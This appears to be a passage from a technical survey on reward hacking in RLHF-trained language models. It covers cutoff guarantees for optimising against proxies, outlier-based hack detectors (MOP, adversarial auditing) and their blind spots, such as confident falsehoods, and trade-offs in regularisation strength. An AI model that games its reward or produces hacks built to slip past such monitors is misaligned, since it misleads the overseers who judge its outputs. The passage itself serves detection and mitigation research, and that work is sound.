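This guarantee is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$. If $k = 0.02$, the designer should pick from the top 20 per cent, which guarantees an average of 0.8. Picking from the top 2 per cent would guarantee nothing, since all of the proxy's error could lie there. If better data reduce $k$ to 0.005, the best choice is the top 10 per cent, with a guarantee of 0.9.

Designers can get $k$ from held-out data, as long as the labels record true values and come from the trusted distribution. This is a better use of the data than assuming that the measured accuracy will survive optimisation, because the formula allows for the error to be concentrated among the chosen actions. But a loose bound weakens the guarantee. If the actual average error is 0.018 and the designer can only prove that it is below 0.16, the formula gives a cutoff at the top 57 per cent instead of the top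 19, and the guarantee drops from 0.81 to 0.43. Designers may then be tempted to optimise harder than the bound allows.

### Looking for unusual responses

Other methods look for signs of hacking in the internal workings of the models. Miao and colleagues use the short numerical code that their reward model, InfoRM, computes for each response. They found that hacked responses had codes far from those of the starting policy's responses, and built a measure called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) on this:

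1. Compute codes for responses from the starting policy, and find their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. For each response from the trained policy, with code $s$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$.
3. Calculate how often a response from the starting policy would be at least that far from the mean.
4. Flag the response if this probability is below 1 per cent. The MOP is the share of responses flagged.

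The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each number in the code normally varies. A shift of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations in a number with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only half of one in a number with a standard deviation of 1. If the starting codes are normally distributed and contain 128 numbers, the squared distance averages 128, and only 1 per cent of the starting responses exceed about 168.

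During training against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used that rise as a signal to stop training. With Llama2-7B, the resulting policy did better in GPT-4 evaluations than one trained with a KL penalty. The researchers also used the MOP to choose InfoRM's compression strength.

The probabilities depend on the starting codes being roughly normal, which Miao and colleagues ensure by filtering out extreme ones. The method also works only with InfoRM's codes. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal features did not reliably correspond to hacking.

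A policy that learned to give much better answers than its starting point could also produce outliers, so an unusual answer isn't necessarily a bad one. Like the KL penalty, the MOP would also miss a fault that is already common. Miao and colleagues checked the measure against hacks identified by GPT-4, which they had told to look for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. The checks therefore provide little evidence about hacks that read well, such as confident falsehoods.

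Huang and colleagues, whose R2M method updates the reward model during training, examined the policy's internal features instead. Their reward model had accidentally learned to reward apologies. The features differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, which is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses one model, the Hacker, to search for ways to exploit a fixed reward model, and trains another, the Auditor, to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal features. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during training. This could catch hacks that nobody had thought to list, but the Auditor may miss any that differ greatly from those the Hacker found.

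All of these warning signs, such as the size of the gradient, are indirect. Someone has to compare them with true quality at least occasionally to find out what thresholds to use.

### Which mistake costs more?

No signal gives the right strength exactly, so designers also need to know whether to err towards too much or too little regularisation. One way to judge this is from the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores. Let $x$ be the distance the policy has moved (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by the distance at which the gold score peaks. The fitted gain, as a share of its maximum, is then $2x - x^2$ for best-of-$n$ and $x(1 - \log x)$ for reinforcement learning.

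| Distance moved | Gain kept, best-of-$n$ | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the best distance | 75% | 85% |
| The best distance | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the best distance | 0% | 61% |
| Three times the best distance | −300% | −30% |

On these curves, a policy that stops at half the best distance loses at most a quarter of the gain, while one that goes to three times the best distance ends up worse than it started. A designer who is unsure of the best distance by a factor of two or three should therefore err on the side of too much regularisation.

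Regularising the proxy too heavily can cause a different problem by slowing training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so the bound is ten times larger when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

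In one experiment, the gold reward's scores were compressed without changing their order. Policies trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models with more varied scores. All the rewards were on the same overall scale, so small numbers alone did not explain the difference. A heavily regularised reward model could have the same fault if it gave most ordinary responses similar scores. A designer who saw little progress might then blame the policy, or weaken the KL penalty, when the proxy was at fault.

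The balance also depends on how bad the worst outcome is and whether it can be undone. The developer of a writing assistant can try a weaker penalty, read the results and go back to an earlier version. A policy that controls insulin doses could harm a patient before anyone notices the mistake. Karwowski and colleagues consider their stopping rule most useful where avoiding Goodharting is essential, since elsewhere training with it can yield less true reward than training without it.
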